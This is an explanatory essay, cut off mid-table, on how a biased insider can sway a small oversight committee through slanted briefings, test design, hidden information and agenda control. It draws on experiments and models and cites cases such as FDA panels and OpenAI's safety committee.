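# How one persuasive insider can sway a small oversight committee

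## What a small oversight committee does and what it means to sway one

An oversight committee is a group of about three to fifteen people who must approve, reject or review what someone else proposes. Governments, companies and hospitals set up these committees when they do not want to leave a decision to one official, or to the person who stands to gain from it. Members usually have other jobs. They meet for a few hours, read what someone has prepared for them, and vote. Often one person in the room, or just outside it, has worked on the proposal for months or years, knows it far better than they do, and wants it to pass.

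For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes panels of outside experts to advise it on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. A panel usually has nine standing members, including physicians and statisticians, and most panels also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. The drug's maker and the FDA's own scientists each present their case, and the panel then gives its advice, often by a vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the advice, but it generally does. The FDA also decides when to consult a panel. Its panels met 38 times in 2024 but only 11 times between January and early November 2025, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

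A company's board of directors does a similar job with more power. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but most of what the directors know about the company reaches them through that same executive. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight people on the foundation's board: seven independent directors and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The foundation has since added directors. Its board appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time.

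The OpenAI Foundation also has a panel for AI releases, its Safety and Security Committee. The committee had four members in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in September 2026. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend heavily on what the company tells them.

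### Where the insider sits

An insider is a person with better access to the facts than the other members and a stake in the outcome. The stake can be money, the ten years a scientist has spent on a therapy, or an official's promise to a minister that a project will go ahead.

An insider's influence depends on their role. A voting member has one vote and may win others if colleagues respect their knowledge. A chair may have no more votes than anyone else but runs the meeting. On a drug panel, the chair must allow balanced presentations by the agency and the company, keep to the agenda and protect the time for discussion, but a chair who wants a particular outcome can use each of these duties to promote it. A presenter without a vote, such as the drug company's medical director, controls much of what the members know when they vote.

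People move between these seats. Altman was a member of OpenAI's safety committee when the board formed it in May 2024, according to OpenAI (2024), and he left that September. Management gave up his vote but still briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, under the arrangement in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Whether this reduces the insider's influence depends on how much a vote is worth compared with a briefing, and simple arithmetic gives a partial answer later.

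### Swaying and informing

To sway a committee, rather than inform it, is to change its decision more than the evidence would have if presented fairly. A committee invites people who know the matter so that it can decide better, and an insider who is right should move it. A change of mind after an insider speaks is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble.

Suppose a panel is about to reject a drug because ten patients died in the treatment group and six in the placebo group. The company's statistician points out that four of the ten died before their first dose, and the panel approves the drug. If the statistician left out nothing relevant, this informed the panel. But if the statistician knew that four of the placebo patients had also died before their first dose and didn't mention it, then these true statements swayed the panel.

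The test therefore compares the actual decision with a hypothetical one that nobody observed. An insider who talks a panel into approving a drug it should have rejected on the evidence of the day has swayed the panel, even if the drug later proves excellent. An insider can also behave badly without swaying anyone, since a slanted presentation makes no difference to the decision if a fair one would have led to the same vote.

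Real cases are hard to classify for this reason. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reported that an FDA panel backed Replimune's melanoma drug in late July 2026 despite persistent concerns from the agency's own scientists. The same week, another panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for a heart disease linked to Duchenne muscular dystrophy, at a meeting that *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) described as contentious. The votes alone don't show that the first panel was swayed or that the second resisted. The members who backed the melanoma drug may simply have weighed the same data differently from the agency. To tell whether a panel was swayed, we would need to know how it would have voted after a fair presentation. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in which researchers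 put the same decision to many groups and change only what the insider does.

### Two reasons to go along

Members can follow an insider because they believe the insider or because disagreeing is unpleasant. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of influence in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, and researchers still use the names. Informational influence is going along with others because one takes their view as evidence about the facts. Normative influence is going along with them to meet their expectations, and so to avoid disapproval or conflict. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A member may vote with a chair she thinks is wrong, or accept the word of an opponent she doesn't want to please.

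Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two with 101 students and a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people match the length of a line with one of three others. The task is easy, and people doing it alone in Asch's work averaged well under one error. Here each student judged 36 lines, and on 24 of them three other participants appeared to give the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the three were accomplices who spoke their answers aloud, and students went along with them an average of 7.1 times. In another version, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, which the experimenters controlled. The average fell only to 5.9. Much of the effect remained when students couldn't see or hear the others, which suggests that they were treating the lights as information, although some had not understood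 that their own answers were anonymous.

The experimenters then kept the partitions and told some students they belonged to a team, and the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.5, about half of the trials on which the others were wrong. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned, unprompted, feeling obliged to the rest of the team, and none of those without a team did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. That is probably right for most of it, though the prize for accuracy also gave each student a reason to think the others were trying hard, and so to trust their answers more. The result is uncomfortable for oversight committees because these teams were strangers who could not see each other, while members of a standing committee are colleagues who share a history and will meet again.

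The distinction between normative and informational influence affects which remedies work. Secret ballots can weaken normative influence, because nobody can disapprove of a vote they can't trace, but they don't correct a false belief that a member sincerely holds. Deutsch and Gerard also noted that a measuring or computing machine can exert informational influence, but hardly normative influence.

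### Why several members are better than one

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for deciding by committee. Suppose a proposal is either good or bad, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of judging it correctly. Suppose too that the members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

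Take five members, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So a committee of five people who each err three times in ten errs about one time in six. A committee of nine such people would err 9.9% of the time. The gain comes entirely from the members' errors cancelling out, so it disappears if they all make the same mistake.

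The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why independence is hard to achieve. Secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but members who have read the same documents and heard the same witnesses still tend to be right or wrong together. Condorcet's figure is best read as an upper limit for members of this skill, and an insider can lower the committee's accuracy in several ways.

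### What a captured vote costs

Without an insider's influence, the five members reject a bad proposal with probability 0.837. If the insider holds one of the five seats and votes to approve regardless of the evidence, at least three of the other four members must vote to reject it. The probability of that is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652. If the insider controls a second vote, all three remaining members must vote to reject, and the probability drops to 0.7³ = 0.343. With three votes, the insider has a majority and the committee cannot reject the proposal.

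| Votes the insider controls | Chance of rejecting a bad proposal | Chance of approving a good one | Average, if half the proposals are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.916 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.973 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Losing a second vote does more damage than losing the first, so an insider who already has a seat has a strong reason to win over one colleague. The right-hand columns show why the damage can escape notice. The captured committee gets better at approving good proposals, and its overall accuracy slips only from 84% to 78% when one vote is lost. With two votes lost, the committee does worse on average than one honest member deciding alone.

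One captured vote does more harm in a smaller committee. In a committee of nine, it lowers the chance of rejecting a bad proposal from 0.901 to 0.806, about half the drop it causes in a committee of five.

### Copied votes

The effect is milder when nobody is biased but one member copies another, perhaps out of respect or for lack of time. The pair then votes as a block that is right 70% of the time, and the committee's accuracy falls to 0.784, the same as that of a committee of three. If two members copy the same colleague, that colleague controls three of the five votes and decides every outcome, so the committee is no more accurate than that colleague alone, at 0.70.

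Copying can even help if the copied member really does know more. Suppose one of the five members is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. If everyone votes independently, the committee is right 89.0% of the time. If one member copies the expert, this rises to 91.0%, so deferring to the best-informed member is sensible. But if that member is an insider who always favours approval, the same habit gives the insider a second vote, and the chance of stopping a bad proposal is 34.3%. The copying member may have no way to tell which case she is in.

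All these figures assume that members other than the expert are equally skilled, that errors are independent apart from the copying, and that a simple majority decides. A different voting rule would change the risk of each kind of error. If approval needed four votes out of five, a committee with one captured vote would still reject a bad proposal 91.6% of the time, but an honest committee would approve a good one only 53% of the time.

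### What a briefing can cost

An insider without a vote can sway the committee by lowering each member's 70% chance of recognizing a bad proposal. Suppose that a slanted briefing reduces that chance to 40% for all five members. If they remain honest and vote independently, they reject the proposal with probability 0.317, which is slightly worse than if the insider had held two of the five votes. Nine equally misled members would reject it with probability 0.267, because Condorcet's argument also implies that when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger committee is more likely to reach the wrong decision.

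Ghosh, Postl and Roy (2017), in *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion*, reached a related result with a more careful model. Their expert knows the facts, always wants the same option and has no vote. He cannot lie, but he chooses in advance how coarsely to report, so members may learn only that the truth lies within some range. Each member also has a private clue, and all vote at once. The expert never worsens the decision of a single decision-maker, but he always worsens that of a committee with seven or more members, and while he is present no committee gains from having more than five. His public report can be strong enough that all members vote with it whatever their own clues, so the vote no longer reflects the information in those clues, and a larger committee loses more of it.

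The model assumes that committee members know exactly how biased the expert is and reason perfectly about it, which overestimates real members. It also assumes that the expert commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts, which few real presenters have to do. The result is still a useful warning against relying on extra seats to correct a one-sided briefing. It doesn't support handing the decision to the expert either, because in the model that is never better than keeping the committee, however small the expert's bias.

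An insider can sway members' votes, or the judgment behind them, at six points in a committee's work: the briefing members read, the agenda that sets the question and the order of decisions, private contact between meetings, the discussion, the vote, and the record that others later use to try to work out what happened.

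## Briefing the committee when the insider supplies the evidence

Most committees decide from a file that somebody else wrote. When an insider writes it, the insider chooses which tests to run, which results to include and which facts every member will know when they meet. The insider can sway members this way without making a false statement, even if they know exactly what the insider wants.

### Choosing the test

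*Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), asks whether anyone can persuade a perfectly rational listener who knows that the other side designed the evidence to sway her. In its example, a judge starts out believing there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

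The same numbers fit an oversight committee. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposals are good, and that the committee approves any proposal with at least a 50% chance of being good. With no test at all, it rejects everything. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 good ones. The insider gets more approvals from a worse test, one that passes every good proposal and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Then 30 good and 30 bad proposals pass, and the chance that a passing proposal is good is

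0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough, so the committee approves 60 of the 100 proposals, twice as many as deserve it. The members know how the test works and why the insider chose it. They still approve because, when a proposal passes, approving it is no worse than rejecting it. They are right 70 times, as often as if they had rejected every proposal without a test, so only the insider benefits from the evidence.

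The insider's best test passes every good proposal and as many bad ones as it can without leading the committee to refuse. The committee's standard of proof therefore limits how many bad proposals the insider can get approved. If members insisted on a 75% chance that a proposal is good, the test could pass only 10 bad proposals alongside the 30 good ones, and the committee would be right 90 times out of 100. At 90%, about three bad proposals would get through. This works only if members keep to the higher standard when they face a proposal with a 60% chance of being good, which may be hard if they think 50% is enough.

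Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot conceal a result once he has it, but many insiders can. Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* describes a version of this in American courts, where a party can consult several expert witnesses and show the jury only the most favourable opinion. Jonah Gelbach, another legal scholar, calls this "expert mining". Suppose a bad proposal has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the insider runs ten independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Committee members who see only a passing result will think a bad proposal had just a 5% chance of producing it. Gelbach considers making parties disclose how many experts they consulted, so that the jury could correct for this. Robertson prefers blinding, where the expert doesn't know which side is asking.

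### One briefing for everyone

A shared briefing can also make a committee less accurate even when it is honest and more accurate than any single member. If five members are each right 65% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 76.5% of the time. If all five then receive a briefing that is right 70% of the time, each has good reason to trust it over their own judgment. But if they all do so, the committee is right only 70% of the time, because the votes no longer reflect five separate judgments.

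The committee members could use the briefing better by voting on their own judgment first and following the briefing only when they split three to two. They would then be right 79.1% of the time.

In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) had students and other volunteers at the University of Edinburgh vote in committees of seven or fifteen on which of two boxes held a prize. Each member got a private clue that was right 65% of the time. In some sessions, all members also saw the same public clue, which was right 70% of the time. Over 60 rounds, members voted simultaneously and without talking, and all earned money when the majority was right.

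When the two clues disagreed, members stuck with their own only 35% of the time in committees of seven and 31% in committees of fifteen. The best strategy was to do so more than 90% of the time. As a result, the decisions of the committees of seven matched the public clue in 97.8% of rounds, and those of the committees of fifteen matched it every time. In the larger committees, accuracy was 82.8% without the public clue and 70.0% with it. The smaller committees showed no significant loss of accuracy, partly because members without a public clue also did badly, voting against their own clue about 15% of the time.

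The main cause seems to be that people underrate the value of combining many weak judgments. After the voting, Kawamura and Vlaseros asked some participants whether they would want a computer to decide for them using the public clue alone or a majority of all fifteen private clues. The majority would have been right 89% of the time, but 60% of those who had just voted with the more accurate public clue chose that clue over the majority. Even among participants who understood the majority's advantage, only 29% expected most of their colleagues to understand it too. A member who doubts that her colleagues understand it may see little use in voting on her own clue.

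How prominently the information was presented also mattered. In another version, the experimenters explained the same 70% information only once, as a background fact about where the prize tended to be, and left it off the voting screen. When members' own clues disagreed with that fact, they followed their own clues 60% of the time, although the committee's decision still matched the fact 92% of the time. The public clue in these experiments didn't come from anyone with a stake in the result, so the loss in the large committees occurred because members relied on the clue, not because it was slanted.

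Suspicion of the expert helps somewhat. In *Corruption in Committees*, Morton and Tyran (2014) put 162 people in Copenhagen into committees of three for a similar guessing game in which members could abstain. In most sessions, one member had a better clue than the other two, who could leave the decision to this expert by abstaining. In later rounds, the expert had a 10% or 35% chance of being corrupt, which meant voting for a fixed colour whatever the evidence.

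In one version, the expert's clue was right 90% of the time and the other members' clues were right 65% of the time. With an honest expert, the less informed members abstained in 87% of their choices. When they knew the expert had a 35% chance of being corrupt, they still abstained in 75%. Under Morton and Tyran's formulas, a committee that left the decision to this possibly corrupt expert would be right 76% of the time, only slightly less than the 77% it would reach if everybody voted.

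Deference did far more harm when the expert was only slightly better than the rest, 83% accurate against 79%. With the same 35% risk of corruption, the committee would be right about 71% of the time if it left the decision to the expert and 86% if members voted. Abstention fell from 26% to 18% in that session, a statistically weak effect. Morton and Tyran found that a small risk of corruption could improve a committee's decisions because it got more members to vote, but that a large risk did more harm than the extra votes could make up for. Their participants didn't know which way a corrupt expert would lean. Real committee members usually know what the insider wants, and earlier experiments that Morton and Tyran cite found that people then vote to offset the bias.

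### Facts that the members never pool

Members often know things that are not in the file. A physician on the panel may have seen a side effect in her own patients, and a statistician may recognise a weak method. This knowledge protects the committee only if members share it. Psychologists have tested whether groups do this by giving them problems called hidden profiles, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone.

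*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* lays out an example with two candidates and three judges, who are in the following position:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three judges have | 3 faults | 3 merits |
| Further facts that each judge alone has | 2 merits | 2 faults |
| What each judge sees | 2 merits, 3 faults | 3 merits, 2 faults |
| What the three judges have together | 6 merits, 3 faults | 3 merits, 6 faults |

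In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, every judge prefers option B based on the facts they have, although option A is clearly better. An insider who writes the committee's shared file can produce this pattern on purpose. If he wants B, he puts B's merits and A's faults in the file and leaves the other facts with whichever members know them.

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered, according to Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*. Later work has mostly agreed. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision, according to *Interpersonal heart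 rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

Most of these experiments used students, so Coffeng and colleagues recruited 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who received salaries and professional training for the job. They sat in 47 groups of three and chose one of three candidates for a management post. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, fewer than the third expected by chance. The candidate most members preferred before the discussion usually won, yet the board members were satisfied with how they had made the decision.

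Half the groups used a discussion procedure, in which either each member argued for an assigned candidate or the group listed pros and cons. Members of these groups felt more strongly that they had weighed both sides, but their decisions were no better. A committee's sense that it weighed both sides is therefore poor evidence that it decided well.

Paying members and giving them a common goal does not solve the problem either. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each fact an agreed rating and paid people for finding the best option, but their groups still did worse than guessing. Their analysis suggested that this was because of what members could remember when the discussion began, which is a reason to have members write down what they know before they meet.

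Some changes do help, according to the evidence reviewed in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). In a study by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 40% of the groups that exchanged facts before anyone named a favourite found the best option, compared with 7% of the groups that began with preferences. Groups have also done better when they had to rank all the options, when members knew who held which kind of information, and when some of them really disagreed. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why, which improved both the exchange of facts and the final choice. Making groups larger or holding them accountable to an outside audience did not help.

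Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the studies Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled, the share of unique facts a group brought out correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision. The share of discussion spent on those facts correlated at 0.25. So it matters most that a fact comes up at all, but that isn't always enough, because people discount facts that go against a view they already hold. One calculation in the review suggests that almost half of groups would fail even if every fact came out. An insider who opens the file with a recommendation therefore shapes members' early preference and, through it, how they judge later facts.

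### A second expert

The obvious remedy for a committee that depends on one biased expert is to hear another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) showed in theory that a lone biased expert withholds substantial information from the person he advises. *Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee* (Plott and Llewellyn, 2015) reports the most relevant experiment for small committees. Five members decided by majority vote on two public goods, which the whole group would share. What each member wanted depended on a fact that only two experts knew. The experts had no vote, but each had preferences about the decision and made a recommendation at the start of the meeting. The experimenters chose experts with opposite biases and told the members what the biases were.

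The experts did not tell the truth, but the committees still decided as if the members knew what the experts knew, because the members anticipated each expert's bias and corrected for it. For example, if one adviser is known to understate costs and another to overstate them, and they report 40 and 60, members can reasonably conclude that the cost is near 50.

This is the most encouraging result in this part of the literature because it doesn't require honest experts, but its conditions are demanding. Both experts were fully informed, and the members knew which way each was biased. A critic who has seen only the insider's file cannot report what the insider left out, so the second expert needs access to the underlying data. Both experts also need to reach the same members, because *Swing voters curse in social networks* (2016) shows that even truthful advice can harm a vote when one expert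 has a larger audience. Later research applies a similar design to AI systems that argue opposite sides.

### Staff and tests of the committee's own

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the insider's advantage comes entirely from choosing the test. If the committee's own staff chose a conclusive test, approvals would fall from 60 to the 30 that are deserved. Committees can rarely repeat every test, but the right to commission their own can help even if they seldom use it.

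Suppose members can order a conclusive test and will do so whenever the file leaves more than a 10% chance that a proposal is bad. The insider's 50–50 file would now lead them to order the test, and only the 30 good proposals would pass. He does better with a file just accurate enough that the members never order the test. About three bad proposals then pass along with the 30 good ones, so approvals fall from 60 to 33.

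Gregor and Michaeli (2022), in *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency*, found this effect in a model of chief executives and corporate boards. The chief executive prepares a report that discourages the board from investigating, but discouraging it limits how many of her favourite projects she can get through. A testing budget may therefore be useful even if the committee never spends it. But the insider must believe that the members would spend it, and a part-time committee with no staff can't easily make that threat credible.

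### More members

Adding members is a weaker remedy. As the first section explained, Ghosh, Postl and Roy found that a committee facing a biased persuader never gains from having more than five members. *Size of committees under outside influence* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2015) gives an earlier version of their model, which can be used to calculate an example. Suppose that the expert's favourite option is right in 60% of cases, and that each member's private clue is right 70% of the time. The expert does best by issuing a favourable report in 86% of cases (0.6/0.7), and all the members follow it. The committee is then right 74.3% of the time, whether it has three members or thirty. Without the expert, three members would be right 78.4% of the time and seven 87.4%.

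Making members better informed helps more than adding members. If each member's private clue were right 90% of the time, a favourable report would have to be convincing enough to outweigh a strong contrary clue, so the expert could issue one in only 67% of cases. The committee would then be right 93% of the time.

A larger committee does help in some conditions. In the later version, Ghosh and colleagues found that three members can be better than one when the expert's favourite is wrong more than half the time, and five can be better still when it is right less than about a quarter of the time. If members' own clues are so weak that they would all vote the same way whatever those clues were, the expert's report does no harm to a large committee and can improve its decision.

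Other models give mixed results. Schnakenberg, in *Expert advice to a voting body*, showed that an expert can manipulate a vote so that every voter is worse off on average, which cannot happen to the lone judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. But Name Correa and Yildirim (2020), in *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee*, recall their earlier finding that a larger committee may deter capture by outsiders, even if the new members know nothing and simply approve. Extra members may therefore help against someone who has to win votes one at a time, but they offer less protection against a report that everyone reads.

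### Whether a tougher board hears less

All these remedies make the committee harder to please. Adams and Ferreira made a serious argument against that in their 2007 paper, "A Theory of Friendly Boards". A chief executive who expects directors to use candid information against her has a reason to withhold it. Shareholders may then do better with directors who are closer to her, because those directors hear more.

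Gregor and Michaeli say this argument belongs to models in which the executive already has the facts and can freely misrepresent them. They reach a different answer for new ventures, where the facts don't exist yet and the executive designs the study that will produce them. Suppose, for example, that a project's value is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100, and the executive wants every project worth more than −40. She designs a study that reports only whether the value is above a cutoff of −40. The projects that pass are worth 30 on average. A neutral board, which approves anything with a positive expected value, accepts them all, including the ones that lose money. So does a slightly sceptical board that requires an average of at least 20.

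A board that demands an average of 50 gets a better study. The executive has to raise the cutoff to 0 for the passing projects to average 50, which screens out the loss-making ones. But when a project is familiar and everyone can see its value, the same board turns down anything worth less than 50, including many projects that would have made money. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, the best board for shareholders is either neutral or strongly sceptical, because a mildly sceptical one turns down some good familiar projects without getting better evidence.

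Field evidence doesn't settle the matter. Gregor and Michaeli cite three studies consistent with better investment when boards have more independent or activist-backed directors, and one consistent with worse investment. The dispute is over what executives told their directors, which can't be inferred from investment results. The two theories are compatible, however. Together they suggest that a committee should set a high standard for evidence the insider has yet to produce, and announce it before the study begins. It should also require insiders to disclose facts they already have, and avoid punishing people who bring bad news early.

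### How a one-sided file shows

A slanted file can be accurate on every page, so checking its statements will not reveal the slant. The committee will learn more by asking how often a bad proposal would have passed the tests in the file. In the example with 100 proposals, the answer is three times in seven. An insider who can't or won't give such a figure has not shown that a pass means much. The committee should also ask for a dated list of every test that anyone planned, started or abandoned. Without it, the committee can't tell whether a single excellent result came from the only test or was picked from ten.

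Another sign is an adjustment made to only one side of a comparison. In the drug example in the first section, the company's statistician removed early deaths from the treatment group and said nothing about those in the placebo group. Members can catch this by asking whether the author applied each correction, exclusion and time limit to both sides.

A committee that sees many files from the same insider can look for a pattern in the test results. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that under the slanted test that serves the insider best, a rejection leaves no doubt, while an approval only just meets the standard. If the insider's proposals always either fail clearly or pass narrowly, he may be designing tests around the committee's threshold. Honest tests of difficult cases can also give narrow results, so this pattern is a reason to commission a test but doesn't prove a slant. How approved proposals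 later turn out is stronger evidence, because half of those in the example are bad.

Before opening the file, each member can also write down what they already know about the proposal, which risks they expect the file to cover, and how they would vote today. If three members listed a risk that the file omits, they should ask the insider about it. If the written votes were divided but everyone agrees after reading the file, the members should find out which facts changed their minds and whether anyone outside the insider's team has checked those facts.

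## Setting the agenda and the order of decisions

Members who have read a fair file and made up their own minds can still lose control of the decision, because someone has to turn their opinions into a vote. The agenda setter is whoever chooses the question, the options or the order of the votes. An insider in that position may get the answer he wants without changing anyone's mind.

### Three options with no clear winner

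Suppose an engineer, a lawyer and a security specialist must decide whether to release an AI system now, release it with limits or delay it. The engineer thinks the system is safe, so she ranks release first, limits second and delay last. The lawyer wants limits, and without them she would rather delay than release. The specialist wants a delay for more tests. He thinks users will get around any limits and that the limits would only make people careless, so he prefers a full release to a limited one.

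If the panel's three members vote on two options at a time, release beats limits, limits beat delay, and delay beats release, each by two votes to one. This is a voting cycle, so whatever the panel chooses, two members would have preferred another option.

Committees often vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. With these three members, an agenda setter who knows their preferences can produce any result:

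| First vote | Option that enters last | Winner if members vote for what they prefer in each pair | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or limits | Delay | Delay | Limits |
| Limits or delay | Release | Release | Delay |
| Delay or release | Limits | Limits | Release |

When members simply vote for the option they prefer in each pair, the last option to enter wins. The engineer can change the result under the first of these orders. She can see that release would lose to delay in the second vote, so she votes for limits in the first, and limits then beat delay. But even if everybody looks ahead, each option still wins under one of the three orders, so the agenda setter can get the result he wants as long as he knows how the members will vote.

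Voting cycles are uncommon in groups this small. If three members ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear one time in 18. A cycle can't appear if all members place the options on the same line from cautious to bold, and each member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. An insider therefore usually needs a method that doesn't depend on a cycle.

### Splitting the question

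Suppose all five members of a panel see the options on such a line. Two want a full release, two want a delay, and all four have limits as their second choice. The fifth wants limits and prefers a release to a delay. Limits would beat either alternative by three votes to two.

Now suppose the chair first asks whether the panel wants to spend the afternoon drafting limits or give a clear yes or no. Four members have yes or no as their first choice, so they vote for a clear answer. The panel then approves the full release by three to two, although three of the five preferred limits to a full release. The two members who wanted a delay could have prevented this by voting to draft limits, but only if they had known how the fifth member would vote afterwards.

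The best-known real case comes from a flying club in the 1970s, whose members included the economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine. The club had to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those. The club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Comparing every pair of 300 fleets would take 44,850 votes, so someone had to break the choice into a short series of questions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the planes and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the fleet the two of them wanted.

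*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) argues that, within some range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. The extent of that range was not yet known. It could not be determined from one meeting, because nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda, so laboratory research followed as a first step towards an answer.

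Four decades later, *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob, 2017) tested a more elaborate design on groups of ten people who had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator knew something about the members' preferences, as a real one might from private conversations, but could not bribe anyone or change the list of options. He could divide the options and the members between two subcommittees, appoint the chairs and set the default option for each subcommittee if it agreed on no other. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority, and all ten members then voted between the two.

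This lets the administrator eliminate an option that would beat his favourite in the full group. He can send it to a subcommittee whose members dislike it, so that it never reaches the final vote. The experimenters named a series of target options and designed an organisation to favour each one. The groups tended to choose the target, and the participants thought the process was fair.

The design depended on keeping the subcommittees apart, so that members could not coordinate, and on nobody else knowing what the administrator wanted. Plott and Merlob suggest that keeping members uninformed may be essential to successful manipulation. So if members think a procedure was fair, that is weak evidence that nobody designed it to produce a particular result.

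### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter has a simpler method when only he can make a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much he can get when voters must either accept his proposal or live with whatever happens if they reject it.

Suppose a company wants to install a diagnostic AI system in as many hospitals as possible. The three members of a review panel want it in two, four and seven hospitals respectively, and each prefers whichever outcome is closest to her own number. If they reject the company's proposal, no hospital gets the system. Zero and eight are equally far from four, so the middle member will accept any proposal up to eight. The company proposes eight, the member who wants seven also accepts, and the proposal passes by two votes to one with twice as many hospitals as the middle member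 wanted. If a panel member could have proposed four instead, four would have beaten eight.

The result depends on the fallback:

| Hospitals with the system if the panel says no | Most the company can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

The further the fallback is below what the middle member wants, the more she will accept to avoid it. If the fallback is above four, say six, no majority will agree to go higher, but the company can keep six by proposing nothing.

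An oversight panel may therefore do better if some decisions don't need its approval. Romer and Rosenthal showed that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some taxes without their approval than if he needs approval for all of them. In the hospital example, suppose the company may use the system in three hospitals without asking. A rejection then leaves the system in three hospitals, and the company can get at most five, whereas a panel with power over every installation ends up with eight. The setter may exploit this in good faith. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a professional, such as a school superintendent, who may believe that the community needs what he is asking for.

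The field evidence comes from Oregon, where voters had to approve any school budget above a legal limit. The limit was based on what each district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year, and in many districts it left the schools with little or nothing if voters said no. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The change is a good test of the theory because it improved the fallback while leaving voters with the same yes-or-no choice, although a school district's voters are not a small committee.

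A deadline can turn a tolerable fallback into a bad one. Suppose the panel could reject the company's plan today and approve a trial in three hospitals next month. The company could then win approval for only five hospitals today. But if it tells the panel that the hospitals will sign with a competitor on Friday, members will expect that rejecting the plan would leave no hospitals with the system, and the company can ask for eight again.

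The calculation assumes a single vote and an agenda setter who knows exactly what members want. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the theory puts very restrictive conditions on the political process. A company that overestimates how many hospitals the middle member will accept and asks for nine gets none, so an insider who is unsure what members want has reason to ask for less.

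### One proposal after another

It might seem that members would do better if they could turn down a proposal and wait for the next. That depends on who makes the next one. Suppose three departments have budgets of 30 each, the three department heads decide by majority, and a finance director can keep making proposals to move money to his own project:

| | Department A | Department B | Department C | Director's project |
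|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 |
| After the second vote | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 5 | 10 | 75 |

Each change benefits two of the heads, who vote for it, but after three votes all the heads are much worse off than at the start.

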